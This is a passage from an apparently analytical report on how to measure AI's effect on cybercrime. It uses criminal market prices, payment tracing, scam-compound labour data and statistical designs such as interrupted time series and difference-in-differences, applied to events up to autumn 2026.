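The table shows which way each market should move if AI has taken over much of the work it can do. These are predictions from economic reasoning, not findings.

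| Service | Price | Quantity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | Down | Down | A chatbot does the same job |
| Phishing kits | Down | Up or down | Kits cost less to make, but some buyers now make their own |
| Malware coding for hire | Down | Up or down | Coders work faster, but some customers no longer need them |
| Call-centre labour | Up or down | Up or down | Voice AI replaces callers, but AI-written messages produce more people to call |
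| Stolen access to company networks | Up or down | Up | Break-ins cost less, but more offenders want to buy access |
| Money laundering | Up | Up | AI does little of the work, and there is more stolen money to launder |

Laundering is the most useful row for judging total crime, because gangs have to launder most of what they steal, however they steal it. If AI has greatly increased theft, launderers should be handling more money and charging a higher commission rate. A police crackdown on launderers would also raise the rate, but it would reduce the amount laundered.

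### Why a lower price is ambiguous

Suppose coders charged $500 for a piece of custom malware in 2022 and sold 100 a month. By 2026 the price has fallen to $300. If sales have risen to 150 a month, coders are probably producing malware more cheaply, perhaps with AI, and more offenders are getting it. If sales have fallen to 50, demand has probably dropped. Customers may be using chatbots to write malware instead, or the police may have scared them off.

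In general, when price and quantity move in opposite directions, the main change was in supply, and when they move together, it was in demand. If supply and demand both changed, the data show only which change was larger. The data also don't identify the cause, since competition between sellers can lower prices without AI.

### Comparing like with like

Average prices can mislead when the products on sale change. For example, a hypothetical market might sell a basic phishing kit that copies a login page and an advanced one that also captures the one-time codes banks send to customers' phones.

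| Kit | Price in 2024 | Sales in 2024 | Price in 2026 | Sales in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $50 | 80 | $40 | 40 |
| Advanced | $400 | 20 | $300 | 60 |

Both kits became cheaper, but the average price per sale rose from $120 to $196 because buyers switched to the advanced kit. A price index avoids this by pricing the same basket in both years. Using the 2024 sales as the basket:

(80 × $40 + 20 × $300) ÷ (80 × $50 + 20 × $400) = $9,200 ÷ $12,000 = 0.77

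Prices therefore fell by 23%. The advanced kit may also have improved. If the 2026 version includes text in 20 languages, which sellers otherwise sell separately for $60, the comparable price is $240. The index is then 0.67, which means prices fell by a third.

Price comparisons also need to account for failed deliveries. Suppose a basic kit cost $50 in 2024 and every buyer received one. If the kit is listed at $40 in 2026 but one buyer in five gets nothing, the average price paid per working kit is $40 ÷ 0.8, or $50, so the effective price hasn't fallen.

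Real products differ far more than these two kits. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* describes sellers on one forum who hide malware from antivirus software. One charges $5 per job or $109 a month, another charges $3,000 a month, and buyers repeatedly report others for not delivering. An average of these prices would depend mostly on which sellers were active.

### How much of cybercrime was for sale before AI

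*Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) is the best baseline for these markets. It studies eight anonymous online marketplaces between 2011 and 2017. It lists 13 components that an offender might want to buy, from malware to cash-out, and uses software to sort about 44,000 listings. It estimates revenue by counting each buyer's review as one sale at the price listed at the time.

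Components meant for other offenders brought in about $8.5 million over the whole period. Cash-out goods, mostly stolen card details, accounted for 93% of this. Malware earned only about $58,000, and the median malware listing cost $5.45. The researchers found no listings for three components, including "customer service" for dealing with victims.

The researchers compared these small sums with ransomware's income, which the FBI put at over $1 billion in 2016. If newcomers could have assembled a ransomware business from parts sold on these markets, sales of those parts should have grown quickly. Sales didn't grow quickly, so the researchers concluded that offenders still faced bottlenecks in work they couldn't easily buy. The study covered only anonymous marketplaces, and offenders may have bought the missing services through private contacts.

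AI can't have saved anyone much on malware that already cost $5. It could make more difference to work that nobody used to sell as a standard product. For example, Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, describes an AI call centre product that supports 25 languages and plays office noise in the background. Services like this deserve more attention than another cheap malware kit, although they are hard to include in a price index because they have no earlier price.

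### From listings to sales

Researchers can collect advertisements easily, but most sales are hard to see. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of traded social media accounts, counted 25,404 listings on the site Fameswap with a combined asking price of $366.7 million. Only 1,590 transactions had a disclosed amount, and those came to $1.16 million. Many other sales probably took place in private, but the asking prices don't show what people paid.

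Some listed prices aren't meant to attract buyers. Van Wegberg and colleagues found that sellers who ran out of stock often kept the listing up and raised the price enormously until they could supply the product again. In one case, the real price appeared in a review that read "good product for $10". Counting such reviews as sales at the displayed price would have overstated revenue by thousands of dollars.

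Reviews also miss some sales. The researchers estimated revenue of about $223 million for all goods on the marketplace AlphaBay, including drugs, while US prosecutors counted $450 million in deposits over a slightly shorter period. The researchers think the prosecutors' figure is somewhat too high, but their own estimate may still have missed up to half the trade.

Marketplaces also disappear. In an exit scam, the operators close the site and keep the money they were holding for buyers and sellers. An exit scam at the marketplace Evolution contributed to a sharp drop in recorded revenue. Someone tracking only Evolution would have seen the trade vanish, although much of it moved to AlphaBay.

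Following the same sellers between sites helps, partly because it holds reputation constant. Van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues (2020), in *Go See a Specialist?*, found that a seller's profile explained sales better than the product's features did. A price cut may therefore be only an unknown seller's attempt to attract a first customer.

### Criminal AI services

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of AI tools sold for crime, covers 2023. Its search of 13,353 listings on nine forums and marketplaces found 14 commercial services, and one seller had posted 11 of the 25 listings for them. The often-quoted total of 212 also includes 198 free projects on two public chatbot platforms.

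The services cost up to $199 a month, which the researchers compare with $399 for a worm called Charybdis. This comparison exaggerates the saving because the worm was a finished product, while subscribers to an AI service received code that might not work. The price of one worm also can't represent the price of malware in general.

Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never got access to any of them. They had working samples of nine other services, but by March 2024 only four still operated, partly because OpenAI had withdrawn the models behind three of the others. Yet 24 of the 25 listings were still online, so a count of listings would have wrongly suggested a stable market.

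The researchers also traced $28,325 in payments to WormGPT over about eight weeks. At its monthly price of €109, or roughly $120, that would cover fewer than 240 monthly subscriptions. The real number of customers was probably lower, since the Bitcoin payments averaged almost $1,000 each. Even the most famous criminal chatbot of 2023 had few paying customers, and some of them paid and received nothing. These payments don't set an upper limit on what AI added to crime, because offenders could use ordinary chatbots for free.

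#### Prices in 2026

Newer figures come mostly from security companies. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) reports that one seller charged about $500 for a face-swapping model for a single operator and about $3,000 for a year's deepfake package. The package costs about $250 a month, so it is worth buying only if it replaces a stand-in who costs more, or helps the buyer win over victims whom a stand-in would have lost.

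TRM Labs also cites a ransomware kit, sold in 2025, that required no coding and cost between $400 and $1,200. LockBit charged $777 to join its lower tier, so the kit was not clearly cheaper than this older option. But the products differ: LockBit also supplied a payment site and took a fifth of each ransom.

Muncaster reports that the security firm Halcyon found 38 posts mentioning AI-powered tools in December and 1,486 in February. This is a 39-fold rise in posts, but there is no count of sales. Many sellers use automated Telegram channels, which could multiply advertisements without adding customers.

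#### Reselling ordinary AI accounts

Most of what Halcyon found was stolen or jailbroken AI services, and a stolen ChatGPT account can cost as little as 10 cents. The low price may mean that thieves have plenty of accounts to sell, or that buyers expect to lose access quickly. Hughes and colleagues describe a lively trade in these accounts, which appeals to people who reach their own accounts' usage limits or want cheap premium access. This trade is a better sign of demand for AI than sales of specialised criminal chatbots are.

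But not all of its buyers are criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial resellers of AI access and links part of the demand to researchers in countries where AI companies restrict their services. Some resellers misrepresent which model they supply, so a steady price for a named model may hide a fall in quality. Hughes and colleagues also found faked offers of access to Claude in 2026.

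### What cheaper coding is worth

Some forum members earn money as freelance programmers. One complained in late 2025 that web development no longer paid because anyone with a chatbot could advertise as a professional. The data Hughes and colleagues added for 2026 include reports of falling prices and dwindling freelance work.

This fits the prediction that AI makes coding cheaper. But the 2025 complaint was about legitimate work, and complaints don't measure the number of jobs. If twice as many people compete for the same jobs, the average freelancer loses half their work even though customers buy as much code as before.

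The effect on crime also depends on how much of an offender's budget goes on coding:

saving in total costs = share of costs × fall in price

A scam company that spends 2% of its budget on coding saves 1% of that budget when the price of code halves. If it spends 40% on people who chat with victims, halving that cost saves 20%. Researchers could therefore learn much more about uplift from labour in scam compounds than from the price of code.

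### Workers in scam compounds

Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching the labour market for fraud. Scam companies should need fewer people to type messages if chatbots replace them, but might hire more if chatbots mainly help each worker handle more victims, since each worker would then bring in more money.

So far there is little sign that AI has replaced scam-centre workers. In July 2026 the United Nations migration agency warned that criminals had trafficked hundreds of thousands of people into scam centres and that its caseload was growing, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Criminal gangs luring hundreds of thousands of people to work* (2026). In August, TRM Labs wrote that the compounds still depended on a large trafficked workforce. Deccan Chronicle's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026) describes a centre that used both AI and forced labour,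 where a worker was ordered to make each victim fall in love within four days.

None of this measures headcount well. The migration agency's caseload can grow because police raids free more people, even while the workforce shrinks. Headcount can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a government crackdown. Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) describes a site that its operators abandoned in January, and reports that the United States had pressed Cambodia to shut the industry down. Kiripost's *Scam Crackdown Leaves Former Workers Struggling to Find New Jobs* describes people who lost their work in the Cambodian crackdown.

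The kind of worker that companies look for may be more revealing than how many they look for. Many of the people trafficked are educated English speakers. If AI translation has made language skills unnecessary, recruiters should stop seeking them out, and the prices gangs charge each other for English-speaking workers should fall towards those for other workers. A raid would be less likely to change the gap between these prices, because it affects both groups.

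*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) reports that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the week of Chinese New Year. Burns Koven uses the drop as evidence that people in East and Southeast Asia play an important role in these scams. The drop could also serve as a measure of automation, since it should shrink as chatbots replace workers who take the holiday off. But one week a year provides little data, and the drop would persist if the people who close deals or launder money still took the week off.

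### Following payments to AI sellers

The most widely quoted figures on what AI adds to scams come from testimony to a US Senate committee by Burns Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis. Chainalysis identified scams whose cryptocurrency addresses had links to Chinese sellers of face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models, and compared them with other scams.

| | Linked to AI sellers | Not linked | Ratio |
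|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven says the figures suggest that AI helps scammers manage more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* goes further, describing the gap as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations, and large gangs probably buy more of everything, including AI, so AI may not explain the gap.

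A hypothetical example shows how much difference this alone could make. Suppose AI has no effect on revenue, and 100 large scams each take $5 million while 900 small ones each take $500,000. Suppose also that 60% of the large scams and 5% of the small ones buy AI tools with cryptocurrency.

| | Large scams | Small scams | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to AI sellers | 60 | 45 | $3.07 million |
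| Not linked | 40 | 855 | $0.70 million |

The scams linked to AI sellers take 4.4 times as much on average, almost the same as the real gap, even though AI added nothing. Detection could widen the gap further, because analysts have more chances to find a link when a scam makes many transfers.

Chainalysis also reports that scams using phishing kits were 688 times as "effective in dollar terms" as regular scams, and that those buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. These figures don't show that a phishing kit multiplies a gang's income by 688. Both tools are much older than generative AI and have far higher ratios, so the ratio of 4.5 for AI sellers is unremarkable.

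The method could also hide part of a real effect. Burns Koven notes that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels. Those scams end up in the comparison group, which shrinks the gap if AI helps them. The 4.5 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what AI adds.

Chainalysis could learn more from the same records by following each scam company before and after its first payment to an AI seller and comparing it with companies of similar size that had not yet bought anything. A company might still buy AI tools because it was already expanding, so the comparison should also include companies that bought something unrelated to AI at the same time.

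We could also use payment records to test the prediction about laundering. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports a Chainalysis estimate that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, using nearly 1,800 wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. The volume has risen as predicted, but without knowing what commission launderers charged, we can't tell whether they were struggling to keep up with demand.

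Some of the growth may also come from better tracing. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) attributes much of the large upward revision for 2023 to organisations such as sellers on Huione, a marketplace for scam and laundering services. Researchers studying these markets need to count sellers of criminal services consistently.

### The TRM Labs index

TRM Labs, which sells blockchain tracing software, scores AI adoption in cryptocurrency crime from 0 to 100. The score rose from 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. It combines how common AI is in each type of crime, how many stages of the crime involve it, and how advanced that use is. Where TRM Labs can't measure these directly, its experts estimate them.

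The index's points have no natural unit, so a rise from 28 to 54 doesn't mean that offenders used nearly twice as much AI. The index also relies partly on published cases, so more reporting can raise the score. It measures AI adoption rather than how much AI adds to cybercrime.

In TRM Labs' data, mentions of AI in scam reports have grown about 25-fold since 2022, but roughly half of that growth came from victims who had used tools such as ChatGPT to investigate the scam. A complaint that mentions AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean the scammer used it. TRM Labs also identified $35 billion in scams in 2025, about twice Chainalysis' estimate of $17 billion. The two firms may define scams differently, but if an analyst switched from one series to the other, the gap would hide most plausible effects of AI.

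TRM Labs sells protection against AI-enabled crime and has little reason to play the threat down, so its negative findings deserve more weight than its score. It has not seen AI used to move ransomware proceeds between cryptocurrency addresses, which launderers had already automated. It says the bottleneck is cash-out, where offenders must pass identity checks or use other people's accounts. It also reports that the number of active ransomware groups grew by 21% between 2024 and 2025, while total ransom payments stayed flat or fell. AI may have helped more groups start up without increasing their total takings, or it may have kept payments from falling further.

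## Comparing trends before and after AI tools arrive

To find out whether AI kept ransom payments from falling further, researchers would have to estimate what payments would have been without it. They can do this in two ways. An interrupted time series projects the trend from before an event and measures how far later data depart from it. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group the event affected with the change in a group it didn't. Both use records of real crimes and work best when the event has a clear date, a large effect and a limited reach.

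### Projecting the old trend

Suppose a website receives 1,000 scam reports in week 0, and the weekly total grows by 10 each week. A new AI tool comes out in week 50. If the earlier trend continued, the site would receive 1,600 reports in week 60. If it receives 1,840 instead, reports are 15% above the projection.

With a full series, researchers fit one equation:

Y = b₀ + b₁ × t + b₂ × D + b₃ × D × (t − T) + error

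The model estimates Y, the number of reports in week t, as b₀ + b₁ × t + b₂ × D + b₃ × D × (t − T). T is the week of the event, and D is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The old trend is b₀ + b₁ × t, b₂ is the immediate jump, and b₃ is the change in weekly growth. The estimated effect k weeks after the event is therefore b₂ + b₃ × k, which can grow or fade.

This is the effect of the event only if the old trend would have continued, nothing else changed at the same time, and people recorded crimes the same way throughout. Researchers also have to allow for seasonal patterns and the similarity between neighbouring weeks. If they treat 100 similar weeks as 100 independent pieces of evidence, their margin of error will be too small.

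### Adding a comparison group

Difference-in-differences removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as a rise in online shopping. For crime counts, ratios usually work better than subtraction, because a large category and a small one rarely grow by the same number of crimes:

relative change = (exposed after ÷ exposed before) ÷ (unexposed after ÷ unexposed before) − 1

The method assumes that both groups would have grown by the same percentage without the event. Researchers can check whether the groups grew at the same rate in earlier years, but their growth could still diverge later for reasons unrelated to the event. The method also assumes that the event does not affect the comparison group. If offenders switch from one group of victims to the other, the method counts the switch twice, as a fall in one group and a rise in the other.

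### Police action against attacks for hire

Both methods can work on cybercrime data. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured whether police action reduced denial-of-service attacks sold by websites called booters. These attacks flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. A month's booter subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many victims are people playing video games.

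The researchers' main data came from honeypots, decoy machines that attackers try to misuse. Booters bounced traffic off the decoys, so the researchers could count attacks without waiting for victims to report them. The researchers also collected the running totals that booters displayed on their sites. Booter operators had a reason to inflate these totals, but the large drops appeared at the same times in both datasets.

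The researchers modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 with a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more than chance alone would imply. The model included growth of about 1% a week, a separate level for each month, and an adjustment for Easter, because attacks rise in school holidays. The coefficient for an FBI operation in December 2018 was −0.393, which converts to a 32% fall in attacks (e^(−0.393) − 1 ≈ −0.32).

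| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The site Hack Forums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrests and website seizures, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

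The researchers looked for unusual dips and then matched them to events, which makes coincidences more likely. Their timeline lists about a dozen events in the period, so a random dip had roughly a one in four chance of starting within two weeks of an event. A single match is therefore weak evidence, but the chance of all five dips matching by luck would be about one in a thousand.

Another team studied the FBI operation using data from only October 2018 to January 2019 and found a smaller reduction. Collier and colleagues suggest that this period was too short to show the usual rise in attacks around Christmas.

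#### Comparing countries

The researchers also checked their results by comparing countries. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on US targets fell by 24%, while attacks on Russian targets fell by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant. Attacks on Dutch targets rose by 146%, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. A worldwide total would have combined these opposite effects.

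The best comparison involves adverts that Britain's National Crime Agency bought on Google from late December 2017 to June 2018. When people in the UK searched for booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks), the adverts warned them that the attacks were illegal. The researchers scaled the numbers of attacks on UK and US targets so that both equalled 100 in June 2016, then compared the slopes of the two trends.

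| | Slope in 2017 | Slope during the adverts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

If the UK slope had risen by 1.5, as the American one did, it would have reached 4.7. If it had stayed at 60% of the American slope, as in 2017, it would have been 4.1. By either estimate, almost all the expected growth disappeared. The vDOS sentencing took place in Britain just before the adverts began, but the dip that followed lasted three weeks, whereas UK attacks stayed flat for months.

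The comparison assumes that attackers mostly choose targets in their own country, since the honeypots record where victims are. This assumption is plausible for teenagers attacking each other's games, but much less so for ransomware or romance scams.

### Why ChatGPT's launch is a weak test

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and offenders in most countries gained access at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Adoption was also gradual. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, members took up AI-assisted coding on a large scale only in early 2026. A gradual effect would look much like an ordinary change in the trend and would probably not start in the week of the launch.

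Other events around the time of ChatGPT's launch may also have affected cybercrime figures. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, which may have prompted more people to report cryptocurrency scams. In December, police took down a group of booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, these attacks then fell by 20–40% worldwide and recovered after about six weeks. An analyst who knew only the date of ChatGPT's launch might have wrongly attributed the fall to the chatbot.

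### The main study of the launch

Hughes and colleagues cite one study that tests statistically for a change at the launch date. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, fitted the equation above to two sets of weekly reports.

| | Malicious internet addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Source | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
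| Reports collected | 464 million | 281,115 |
| Immediate jump per week | 1,120,000 | 722 |
| Jump relative to the old trend | 24% | About 76% |
| Change in weekly growth | −16,670 | +10 |

The percentages come from projecting each old trend to the launch date. Both jumps are statistically significant, and Luu and Samuel conclude that the launch is associated with a substantial increase in cybercrime.

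#### Malicious addresses

AbuseIPDB collects internet addresses that website owners and system administrators report for activity such as spamming and hacking. The number of reported addresses doesn't measure the number of crimes, and the person behind an address may not be after money. The number would also rise with more administrators or more automated reporting, even if attacks didn't change.

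The later decrease of 16,670 a week adds up to about 800,000 over the remaining 48 weeks or so, although Luu and Samuel call it "trivial" compared with the jump of 1.12 million. That leaves a gap of 320,000, or about 6% of the projected level, so the estimated effect shrank by more than two thirds in less than a year. The decrease is not statistically significant, however, so the data can't establish whether the effect lasted.

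A temporary rise could still be due to AI, for instance if defenders adapted. But it would be strange for the rise to fade while more offenders were adopting AI.

#### Cryptocurrency scams

The second dataset has a more basic problem because its series begins in January 2021, but the reporting site, Chainabuse, launched on 18 May 2022 (TRM Labs, *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool*, 2022). Chainabuse did not exist for about 72 of the 100 weeks before ChatGPT's release.

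The early reports may come from an older site, Bitcoinabuse.com. TRM Labs (2023) announced in October 2023 that it had bought that site and combined its past reports with Chainabuse's. If the data include those reports, the comparison is between periods when people used different websites. Chainabuse was also only six months old when ChatGPT came out, and a new reporting site can receive more reports because more people have heard of it.

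The totals don't match either. The fitted values from a least-squares line of this kind add up to the total of the data it was fitted to. The published coefficients imply a total of about 163,000 reports, not 281,115, so roughly 118,000 reports seem to be missing from the regression. If most of them fall in one period, they could change the size of the jump.

#### What the checks add

Luu and Samuel repeated the analysis with a model that allows neighbouring weeks to resemble each other. The jump in malicious addresses was the same size, with a slightly wider margin of error. For cryptocurrency scams, they also controlled for the price of Bitcoin and found a jump of 700 reports a week, with a 95% confidence interval from 58 to 1,342. Even if the reports are reliable, the true jump could be anything from very small to more than a doubling of weekly reports.

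The study doesn't use a comparison series, though it notes that one would strengthen the design, and it warns against reading the results as proof of cause. It is evidence that two reporting sites recorded more after November 2022 than their earlier trends implied, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of uplift.

### Placebo tests and statistical power

A placebo test repeats the analysis where AI should have had no effect. For instance, a researcher can pretend that ChatGPT came out on each of 20 earlier dates and measure the jump each time. Suppose three of those dates show a jump at least as large as the real one. Counting the real date, four of 21 dates, or 19%, have a jump that large, so the real jump is not unusual.

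The placebo dates need to fall before the AI tool's actual launch, so the test requires several years of earlier data. AbuseIPDB's series covers only 48 weeks. For the Chainabuse series, an obvious placebo date is 18 May 2022, when the site launched, because a jump then would suggest that the site's launch had changed the reporting.

Researchers can also run the same test on a placebo crime, one that AI should barely affect, such as card theft using devices hidden in cash machines. It should be a crime that victims report through the same channel as the crime under study. If reports of both rise by 24%, victims are probably reporting a larger share of crimes. If only the crime under study rises, a general increase in reporting is a less likely explanation, although publicity about AI scams could still have led more victims to report that crime.

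When a test finds no effect, its statistical power matters. Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. For a test to detect an effect four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate.

In Luu and Samuel's more cautious models, malicious addresses would have to jump by about 19% for the test to have this power. Cryptocurrency scam reports would have to nearly double. A researcher using the scam series could easily miss a 20% effect, which would add $100 billion to Lukosiute and colleagues' baseline.

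### Languages in which scams used to be clumsy

A better comparison would be between attacks that AI helped to different degrees. Many offenders could already write passable English or copy an English template, but far fewer could write natural Japanese. If AI removed a language barrier, phishing should have grown faster in Japanese than in English.

Here is an invented case:

| Language | Phishing emails before | Phishing emails after | Growth |
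|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 100,000 | 190,000 | 90% |
| English | 1,000,000 | 1,300,000 | 30% |

Dividing 1.90 by 1.30 gives 1.46, a relative rise of about 46%. If Japanese phishing had grown at the English rate, there would have been 130,000 emails, so the other 60,000 are the estimated effect of AI's greater help in Japanese. Subtracting the growth rates would give 60 percentage points, which is a share of the old total, not of the total expected without AI.

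Several things could break this estimate:

- AI may have helped with English too. If it raised English phishing by 10%, the full effect on Japanese phishing would be 1.46 × 1.10 = 1.61, or 61%.

- Japanese phishing may already have been growing faster. If it would have outgrown English by 15% anyway, the estimate falls to 1.46 ÷ 1.15 = 1.27, or 27%.

- Offenders may have switched languages. Suppose AI led them to send 50,000 emails in Japanese that they would otherwise have sent in English. Without AI, there would have been 140,000 Japanese emails and 1,350,000 English ones, the same total as with AI. The method would still report a 46% rise.

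- Something else may have changed in Japan, such as a new phishing kit aimed at Japanese banks or a filter that catches more Japanese email.

Two languages also provide very little data, however many emails the researcher collects. Suppose growth in each language typically varies by about 20% for reasons unrelated to AI. Two languages would then differ by 46% or more almost one time in five, even if AI had no effect. With ten languages in each group, a 46% gap between the group averages would be more than four times its standard error.

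A study of many languages could also rank them by how well translation software handled them before 2022. If AI tools helped attackers by improving their language, phishing should have grown most in the languages that the old software handled worst. Attacks that use almost no language, such as automated password guessing, would be a placebo test. If password guessing against Japanese accounts also grew 46% faster than elsewhere, language was probably not the reason for the growth in phishing.

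### Blocks, outages, bans and open models

#### Italy's block

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. The block is an imperfect experiment. Its dates are clear and neighbouring countries kept their access, but people could evade it with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, and scammers abroad could still use ChatGPT to target Italians.

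Suppose ChatGPT had increased fraud by its users by 10%, and a third of fraud against Italians came from users in Italy. If half of those users got around the block, fraud against Italians would fall by only about 1.5%. Four weeks of complaints would be very unlikely to reveal such a small drop. The block also came early, when few offenders had built their work around AI, so even a precise estimate would be a poor guide to AI's effect on fraud in 2026.

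#### Outages

AI companies have repeated outages, usually for reasons unrelated to crime. A researcher could compare the number of new phishing pages during each outage with the number at the same hour in other weeks. If the hourly count typically varies by 20%, the researcher couldn't detect a 5% drop from a single outage, but the average over 100 outages would have a standard error of about 2%.

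The result would measure how much offenders depend on one AI service from hour to hour. During an outage they may wait, switch to another model or send messages they prepared earlier, so crime might drop only slightly even if AI adds a lot to it over a year. Some outages also affect the hosting or email services that offenders use, which could reduce crime for reasons unrelated to AI.

#### Account bans

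When an AI company bans a batch of accounts, specific people lose access on a known date. The company could compare their activity with that of similar offenders it banned later. But it may catch people when they are unusually busy, in which case their activity would fall even without a ban.

If the company bans accounts automatically above a certain risk score, accounts just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, which makes them a fairer comparison. The company would still need to link the accounts to phishing pages, malware or payments. Replacement accounts are cheap, so if a ban appears to have no effect, the offender may just have returned with a new account within an hour.

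#### Open models

The release of an open model changes access permanently, because developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded. But offenders and defenders everywhere can download it on the same day, and new models appear so often that the effects of one release overlap with those of the next.

A release would be more informative if the new model were much better than earlier ones in only some languages or at only some kinds of attack. Researchers could then predict which crimes should rise and compare them with the rest. They should record the prediction before looking at the crime data, because with dozens of releases to choose from, they could almost always find one near a jump in crime.

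### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The latest attacks may offer a clearer test than ChatGPT's launch, because the change seems to have been fast and authorities have linked it to a particular kind of tool. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which Britain's NCSC published in November, describes attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally built for security testing that let AI agents carry out an attack. According to Martin, attackers combine them with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

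#### Britain's "marked rise"

The NCSC has seen a marked rise since September but gave no count. It said the tools don't let a typical attacker do anything they couldn't do otherwise. Some attackers may therefore have switched to the tools without attacking more often. A difference-in-differences study would need the total number of attacks, whether or not they involved AI.

It is also difficult to establish when a rise began. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in early November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in known software flaws. Three weeks later, the agency described a rise that had begun in September. The two statements may refer to different things, since attackers can also break in with stolen passwords. Reports may also have reached the agency late.

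Britain's count of its most serious cyber incidents is a poor measure of crime for profit. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate had held roughly steady since the previous October, and that most of the incidents now came from hostile states. The numbers are also so small that, even if they varied only by chance around a known average of four a week, detecting a 20% rise reliably would take nearly a year.

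#### Japan's breach reports

Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives how many cases of unauthorised access organisations reported to Japan's privacy regulator. Subtracting the later figures from the total since April leaves the cases for April to August, which can then be averaged.

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
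| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The regulator received 830 reports in those 16 days. At September's rate it would have received about 160, and random variation can't explain the difference. Reports were already rising, with the daily rate growing by 61% from April–August to September, but another 61% increase would have produced only about 260 reports, less than a third of the actual number.

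A rise in reports doesn't show how many attacks AI added, even though *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. The figures could also overstate the rise in attacks. They record when organisations reported a breach, which may be long after the break-in, and one attack on a shared software supplier could lead to dozens of reports from its customers.

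Publicity could also have increased the number of reported break-ins. *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 12 October Japan's ruling party was warning of "a state of emergency in cyber space". Companies that read such warnings may search their logs and find old intrusions. If this explains much of the surge, many of the break-ins reported in October should date from months earlier, whereas most should date from late September or October if attacks really did surge.

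News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that AI has removed the language barrier that once protected Japanese companies from foreign hackers. This may explain part of the longer rise, but it is a poor explanation for a fivefold increase in the daily rate between September and October. Chatbots could write fluent Japanese long before then, so the new attack tools fit the timing better.

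*Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) reports that attackers hit South Korea in the same weeks as Japan, so South Korea is an unsuitable comparison country for measuring AI's total effect. It could still help test the language explanation. If that explanation is right, break-ins that began with a Korean or Japanese phishing email should have risen much more than similar break-ins in Britain. Those that began with an unpatched server should have risen by about the same proportion in all three countries.

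#### Recorded vulnerabilities

By mid-November 2026, researchers and software makers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It found that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, a share that had barely changed.

Even if the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited stays at 1.4%, the number exploited doubles from 700 to 1,400 when the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. The 2026 figure may still grow, because attackers have had little time to use flaws that became public in the autumn.

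The number of exploited flaws can double without the number of victims doubling. Attackers may use one flaw against thousands of companies and another against only one. With more flaws to choose from, they may also break into the same companies in different ways.

A better test would count attacks on flaws that were already public before 2026. AI can't have increased the number of these flaws, so a sudden rise in attacks on them would suggest that attackers had become faster or more numerous.

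### Data that would turn the rise into an estimate

Researchers could avoid much of the reporting problem by using honeypots, as Collier and colleagues did. These decoy servers with known weaknesses record attacks whether or not companies are paying attention. If operators kept the same decoys running in Japan, Britain and other countries from 2024 onwards, researchers could project the earlier trend and measure how far attacks in September and October 2026 departed from it.

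A honeypot can't show what a successful attack costs, so researchers would also need records from regulators, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. The most useful details for each incident would be:

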